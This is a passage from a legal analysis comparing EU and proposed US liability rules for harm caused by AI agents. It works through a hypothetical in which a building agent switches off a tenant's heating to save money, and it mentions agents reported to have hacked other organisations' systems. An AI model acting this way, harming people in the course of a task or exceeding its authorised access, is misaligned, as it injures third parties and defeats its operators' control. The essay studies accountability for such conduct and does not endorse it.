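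Claimants also get help with proof. Once a claimant shows that a claim is plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The court presumes the product was defective if the company refuses, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of injury, or if it obviously malfunctioned during foreseeable use. If the technology is so complex that proof remains excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that the defect or the causal link is likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

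A developer that can still update its agent also remains responsible for failing to supply an update needed to keep it safe. For hosted agents, this rule serves much the same purpose as the American duty to warn after a sale, and arguably protects people better, since an update also protects those who never read notices.

Companies other than the original developer can also be liable. A business that substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, is liable as a manufacturer. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the claimant can sue the importer. When several companies are liable for the same damage, the claimant can recover the full amount from any one of them.

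Under the directive, only human beings can sue, so the property company couldn't use it to recover the cost of a wrecked boiler. They can sue only over death, bodily injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property not used exclusively for work, or the loss of data not used for work. A purely financial loss is not enough, so Sebastian Heyneman, whose agent committed him to a sponsorship in Davos, couldn't use it to recover what he paid.

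### The heating case in Dublin

Suppose the occupied flat is in Dublin, the agent came onto the market after December 9, 2026, and Ireland has implemented the directive. The tenant's damages are €1,000,000, and responsibility divides as before, with 25% for the developer, 65% for the property company and 10% for the tenant.

The tenant has a physical injury and a product to sue over, so the main dispute would be whether the product was defective. The developer would argue that switching off a safeguard against an express instruction is a deliberate act, not a lapse of concentration. The tenant would answer that the developer supplied the switch and that busy people predictably use such switches. The tenant seems to have the better argument, especially because the developer advertised the agent for any operation. Tenants are also entitled to expect that software won't leave them in the cold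 to save a landlord money.

Under the directive, a third party's contribution doesn't reduce a manufacturer's liability for a defective product, although a court can reduce the award for the victim's own fault. If the agent was defective, the developer would therefore owe the tenant up to €900,000 despite the manager's mistake, and could then seek €650,000 from the property company under Irish law. In an American state with several-only liability, the developer would owe $250,000. The directive's rule would also let the tenant recover a stranger's share from the developer if the stranger exploited a security weakness to trick a defective agent into turning off the heating.

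The tenant probably has no claim against the property company under the directive, because using a switch that the developer provided is unlikely to count as a substantial modification. A claim against the company would instead depend on ordinary Irish negligence law. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault-based claims over AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

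The developer's best remaining defence is that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the relevant time. Member states may restrict this defence. It is also hard to establish, because the developer must show that the defect was undiscoverable, not just that it didn't know about it. Here, a few tests in a simulated building would probably have revealed the defect.

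The directive makes developers pay for their customers' carelessness, as joint and several liability does in American law. Developers can fairly complain about this, but they chose those customers, and the tenant had no part in the choice. Developers may also object to the presumptions, which will occasionally make them pay when nothing was wrong with the product. But the developer, rather than the tenant, usually holds the logs and test results that would rebut a presumption.

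A more serious criticism is that the directive ignores the money lost when agents spend badly, which can be a great deal. One reply is that other laws protect consumers and businesses can protect themselves by contract. A bank can do that, but a small firm on standard terms has little power to bargain.

### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on developers, which it calls providers, and deployers that apply before anyone gets hurt, but it doesn't give injured people a right to damages. It defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use outside the intended purpose that may result from "reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems", including other AI systems. The intended purpose depends on the provider's sales material as well as its instructions, so an advertisement for "any operation" would widen that purpose.

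The definition matters mainly for systems the Act classifies as high-risk. Their providers must assess the risks of foreseeable misuse and tell deployers in the instructions when it could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. They must also design the system so that people can oversee it, taking into account people's tendency to trust machines too much. Deployers must follow the instructions, monitor the system, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

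This divides the duties more clearly than the American defences about sophisticated buyers do. If the heating agent were high-risk, the developer would have to tell the property company that the agent might cut off heating to occupants, and the company would have to put a trained person in charge.

The heating agent probably isn't high-risk, though. The Act's list includes safety components used in managing the supply of heating, but that seems aimed at infrastructure rather than the radiators in one building. A deployer that uses a general agent for a high-risk purpose can become the provider. The original provider must then help the deployer comply, unless it had clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one. Developers therefore have a reason to rule out such uses in writing, though doing so would conflict with advertisements that place no limits on use.

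Only part of the Act applies so far. Its bans on certain uses took effect in February 2025, and its duties for general-purpose models in August 2025. The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone them to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws regulate. Once the high-risk duties apply, a provider that leaves a foreseeable danger out of its instructions may face a fine and, under the product liability directive, a presumption that its product is defective.

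### The AI LEAD Act

The fullest American proposal is the AI LEAD Act (*S. 2937*), which Senators Dick Durbin (D-Illinois) and Josh Hawley (R-Missouri) introduced in September 2025. It went to the Judiciary Committee and, like the RISE Act, will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress enacts it first.

Hawley compares AI to a defective toy car in *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025), from Senator Josh Hawley's office. Parents can sue the maker of the car, he says, so they should be able to sue the maker of the AI. Under the bill's text, the U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act*, a person harmed by an AI system could sue its developer in federal court on four grounds:

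- The developer was careless in designing the system.
- It was careless about giving adequate instructions or warnings.
- The system didn't do what the developer had expressly promised.
- The system was defective and unreasonably dangerous "when used or misused in a reasonably foreseeable manner", even if the developer took all possible care.

The warning claim mostly follows the Restatement. The claimant must prove that the developer knew of the risk, or should have foreseen it, when the system left the developer's control. A warning must suit an ordinary user, and the developer isn't liable for a risk that is open and obvious to such a user. If the user is under 18, courts would presume that the risk was not obvious, which would matter in cases like *Raine*. The warning provisions don't mention dangers discovered after a sale, so a claimant might need state law for those, although an agent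 hosted by its developer has arguably never left the developer's control.

Two definitions would help victims more than the warning rules do. A system's "design" includes its "unexpected skills or behaviors", so a developer couldn't easily deny that it designed an agent to turn off heating. "Harm" includes financial and reputational injury, which would remove the economic loss rule as an obstacle for Heyneman. Businesses may not benefit from that, because the section on who may sue lists only individuals and classes of individuals as private claimants, although the headings of the liability sections refer to harm to a "business or consumer".

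A deployer would be liable as if it were a developer if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it contrary to its intended use. A substantial modification is a deliberate change that the developer neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated and that alters what the system is for or how it works. Where a developer hasn't specified an intended use, courts would infer one from the market the developer targeted and how it distributed the system.

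The bill would also make contract terms unenforceable if they waive rights or unreasonably limit liability for harm caused by the system. This would apply to contracts between developers and deployers as well as to consumer terms. In the heating case, the clause that capped the property company's claims at $24,000 might therefore be unenforceable. The indemnity is harder to classify, because it leaves the developer liable to the tenant and only shifts the cost afterwards.

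### The heating case under the AI LEAD Act

The tenant has a good warning claim. A developer that sells an agent for buildings should foresee that it may turn off heating to save energy, and that risk wouldn't be obvious to ordinary users. The tenant must still prove that a better warning would have made a difference, and the bill contains no heeding presumption. The strict liability claim doesn't require that proof. It also covers foreseeable misuse, which should include the manager's decision to switch off the confirmation step.

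Under the bill, the property company could be dismissed from the federal suit, even though the jury assigned it 65% of the fault. A deployer is liable as a developer if it makes a modification the developer didn't anticipate or misuses the agent "contrary to its intended use". If it has done neither, and the developer is before the court and able to pay, the court must dismiss the deployer when it asks. Here, the developer built the switch, so it can't call the manager's use of it an unanticipated modification. It's also not clear that the manager misused the agent, since he used a building agent to run a building.

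The tenant could presumably still sue the company for negligence under state law, because the bill displaces only state law that conflicts with it. But the bill doesn't specify what happens to the company's 65% in the federal case, or whether to deduct the tenant's own 10%, so the developer might owe anything from $250,000 to the full $1,000,000.

The drafting is also confusing where both companies are liable. Each may be "jointly and severally liable", but only "for the portion of harm caused by that person's conduct". Those phrases normally contradict each other, so a court would have to decide which to follow.

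If the developer is insolvent or beyond the reach of American courts, the bill allows the deployer to be held liable in its place. The property company could then owe what the developer would have owed, with a right to reimbursement that is worth little if the developer is insolvent. This solves a problem for injured people. It would also give buyers a reason to check that the company behind a cheap agent can pay for its mistakes.

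But the stand-in rule covers too many people. The bill defines a deployer as anyone who uses an AI system for personal or commercial purposes, so a person who runs an agent at home could be liable for a bankrupt developer's failings. The word "may" in the rule gives judges some room to refuse to hold a deployer liable, but limiting the rule to businesses would be better.

Critics could also say that the bill covers far too much. Its definition of an AI system includes software that uses any computational method, "dynamic or static", to facilitate decisions, so it covers many spreadsheets. But a claimant must still show a defect, carelessness or a broken promise, and simple software rarely hurts anyone, which partly answers the objection.

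A third problem is retroactivity. The bill would apply to any suit filed after enactment, even over an earlier injury, according to the sponsors' summary from the Senate Judiciary Committee, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*. That seems fair for careless conduct that was already wrongful under state law. Applying the bill retroactively is harder to defend for strict liability or purely financial losses, where a developer may have set its prices assuming it would owe nothing.

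Supporters of the bill, including the Tech Justice Law Project, argue that liability makes companies think about safety while they are still designing a system. In a one-page description, the Senate Judiciary Committee adds that the bill doesn't prescribe any steps, so developers are free to find the cheapest way to be safe. But without prescribed steps, developers won't know in advance whether a jury will think they did enough.

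### Reckless design and reckless deployment

After developers disclosed that their agents had broken into other organisations' systems, Hawley announced another bill, the AI Agent Accountability Act, on September 29, 2026, this time with Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat. On October 1, Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) described the bill as upcoming, while Graham's *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (2026) described it as introduced.

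According to Roll Call, the plan would make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. Criminal penalties for hacking would clearly apply to AI companies and to users who deploy an agent to commit crimes. This divides responsibility more neatly than the AI LEAD Act does, because each side answers for its own conduct. However, recklessness usually means consciously ignoring a serious risk, which is much harder to prove than carelessness.

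The standard is somewhat uncertain. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports that developers would be liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills, which sounds more like negligence than recklessness. A developer that never thought about limits might escape liability under a recklessness standard but not under a negligence standard.

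The bill wouldn't help the tenant, because the agent had permission to control the boiler and didn't hack anything. Even if Congress extended the same standards to injuries, the manager who flipped a switch without knowing what it could do was probably careless but not reckless. The developer might be reckless if it ignored its own tests showing the danger.

At a Senate hearing on September 30, two of Hawley's fellow Republicans, Rick Scott and Joni Ernst, stressed the need to keep up with China. That objection seems weak against a recklessness standard, because a company can avoid liability without great expense. The stronger objection is that the bill may achieve too little. The best justification for the bill is that existing hacking law often requires proof of intent. The law professor Paul Ohm told the hearing that legislators wrote that standard for human perpetrators.

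### Liability despite reasonable care

Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed going further in a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act, which she released on October 7, 2026, according to Targeted News Service. The draft would make developers pay for harm caused by their agents even if the developers took reasonable care, Stanciuc reports. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, writes that the draft aims to make it easier for third parties to sue developers.

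The tenant is such a third party. Under this rule, the developer couldn't defend itself by showing that it had tested the agent thoroughly or written a sensible manual. It would have to argue instead that the manager caused the harm, which is a weak argument when the agent turned off the heating by itself. Much would still depend on the details of the law. A bill could keep developers liable for foreseeable misuse, or excuse a developer whose customer disabled a safeguard.

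It would matter just as much whether the developer had a right to contribution, meaning it could recover part of the money from a careless deployer. With that right in place, the property company would still have a financial reason to keep confirmations on, and the tenant could still collect from the developer first.

The three laws differ more when the facts change:

| Change to the heating case | EU directive | AI LEAD Act | CLAIM Act draft |
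|---|---|---|---|
| The manager had seen the better of the two warnings | The developer may still be liable, because a warning can't cure a defective design | The warning claim probably fails, but the design and strict liability claims remain | A careful warning doesn't excuse the developer |
| Thorough tests had never shown the agent turning off heating | The developer is liable for a defect unless nobody could have discovered it | The negligence claims probably fail, and the tenant needs the strict liability claim | The developer is liable despite its care |
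| The manager meant to freeze the tenant out | The developer can call the use unreasonable, but if the agent was defective his crime doesn't reduce the award | The property company may be liable as a developer, for intentional misuse | The result depends on how the final text treats users' crimes |

The second row shows the main argument for the CLAIM Act. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care can't eliminate the risk that agents will harm third parties. When an agent causes harm even though everyone was careful, Trahan's draft would make the company that profits from the agent bear the loss instead of the injured person.

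One objection, which Herbosch's proposal also faces, is that a developer that pays for accidents it had no sensible way to prevent might withdraw useful agents. A supporter could reply that the accidents cost the same whoever pays for them, and that a developer can spread the cost over all its customers. Spreading the cost works well for heating, where injuries are rare and insurable, but less well for a free or very cheap agent.

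Others think Congress needn't act. Eastland reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks consider existing liability laws more effective than new rules. According to Stanciuc, Bessent told Congress that the surest route to safety is to make creators "liable for what they build and generate". Taken literally, his statement describes Trahan's draft better than existing law, which usually requires carelessness or a defect.

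Gabriel Weil, who favours broad liability, told Bloomberg that agents could do things that would be crimes if a human did them, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". In *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, Weil (2026) calls for three changes to hold AI companies accountable for their systems. Ohm, who praised the common law's flexibility at the hearing, is more confident that judges can adapt it, but he too urged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers.

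### Which state laws would survive?

States are writing their own liability rules in the meantime. MultiState's *Who Pays When AI Causes Harm?* describes bills in Illinois, New York and elsewhere that would apply product liability to AI, including liability for inadequate warnings. Some states would make developers and deployers jointly liable, while others would protect companies that follow a recognised system for managing risk. Such a safe harbour resembles Ball's proposal for certified developers and has the same weakness, which is that the standard may be too low.

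New Jersey's Assembly Bill A5607 would make chatbot providers liable for injuries even if they had taken all reasonable care, according to Giella (2026), in *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard*. The sponsors introduced it on October 5, 2026, and it was still in committee in mid-November. Its wording might not cover the tenant's case, because it requires providers to make sure that using a chatbot "does not cause injury to a user". The tenant never used the agent, and a court might not regard software that runs boilers as a chatbot.

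Federal law can pre-empt (override) state law, and the federal proposals differ greatly in how much they would pre-empt. The AI LEAD Act would set a minimum, so states could keep or pass stronger protections that fit its aims of preventing harm and holding companies accountable. The RISE Act would override most state claims over professionals' use of AI.

A draft from Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, combines both approaches. Her office lists the same four grounds for suing developers as the AI LEAD Act, and the same two for holding deployers liable. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* notes that the draft would also make unreasonable contractual limits on liability unenforceable. The draft would pre-empt some state AI regulation but leave room for stronger protections.

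In June 2026 Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, released a broader draft called the Great American AI Act. It would pre-empt certain state AI laws for three years, and a safety group immediately complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft would stop states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*.

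Ordinary negligence law applies to everyone and doesn't single out AI, so the tenant's basic claim should survive a ban worded like that. The ban is more likely to cover a state law written specifically for AI developers. California's section 1714.46 falls somewhere between, because it mentions people who use AI as well as people who develop it, and it regulates what they may argue in court rather than how they build AI. A developer would risk little by arguing that the ban covers section 1714.46, so Congress would do better to say expressly what happens to state tort claims.

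The same draft might also help injured people indirectly. Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, in *Frequently Asked Questions Great American AI Act (discussion draft)* (2026), says that large developers would have to report safety incidents to federal and state regulators and submit to outside audits. If the tenant's lawyer could obtain a report of an agent shutting off essential services, the developer would struggle to argue that the cold flat was unforeseeable.
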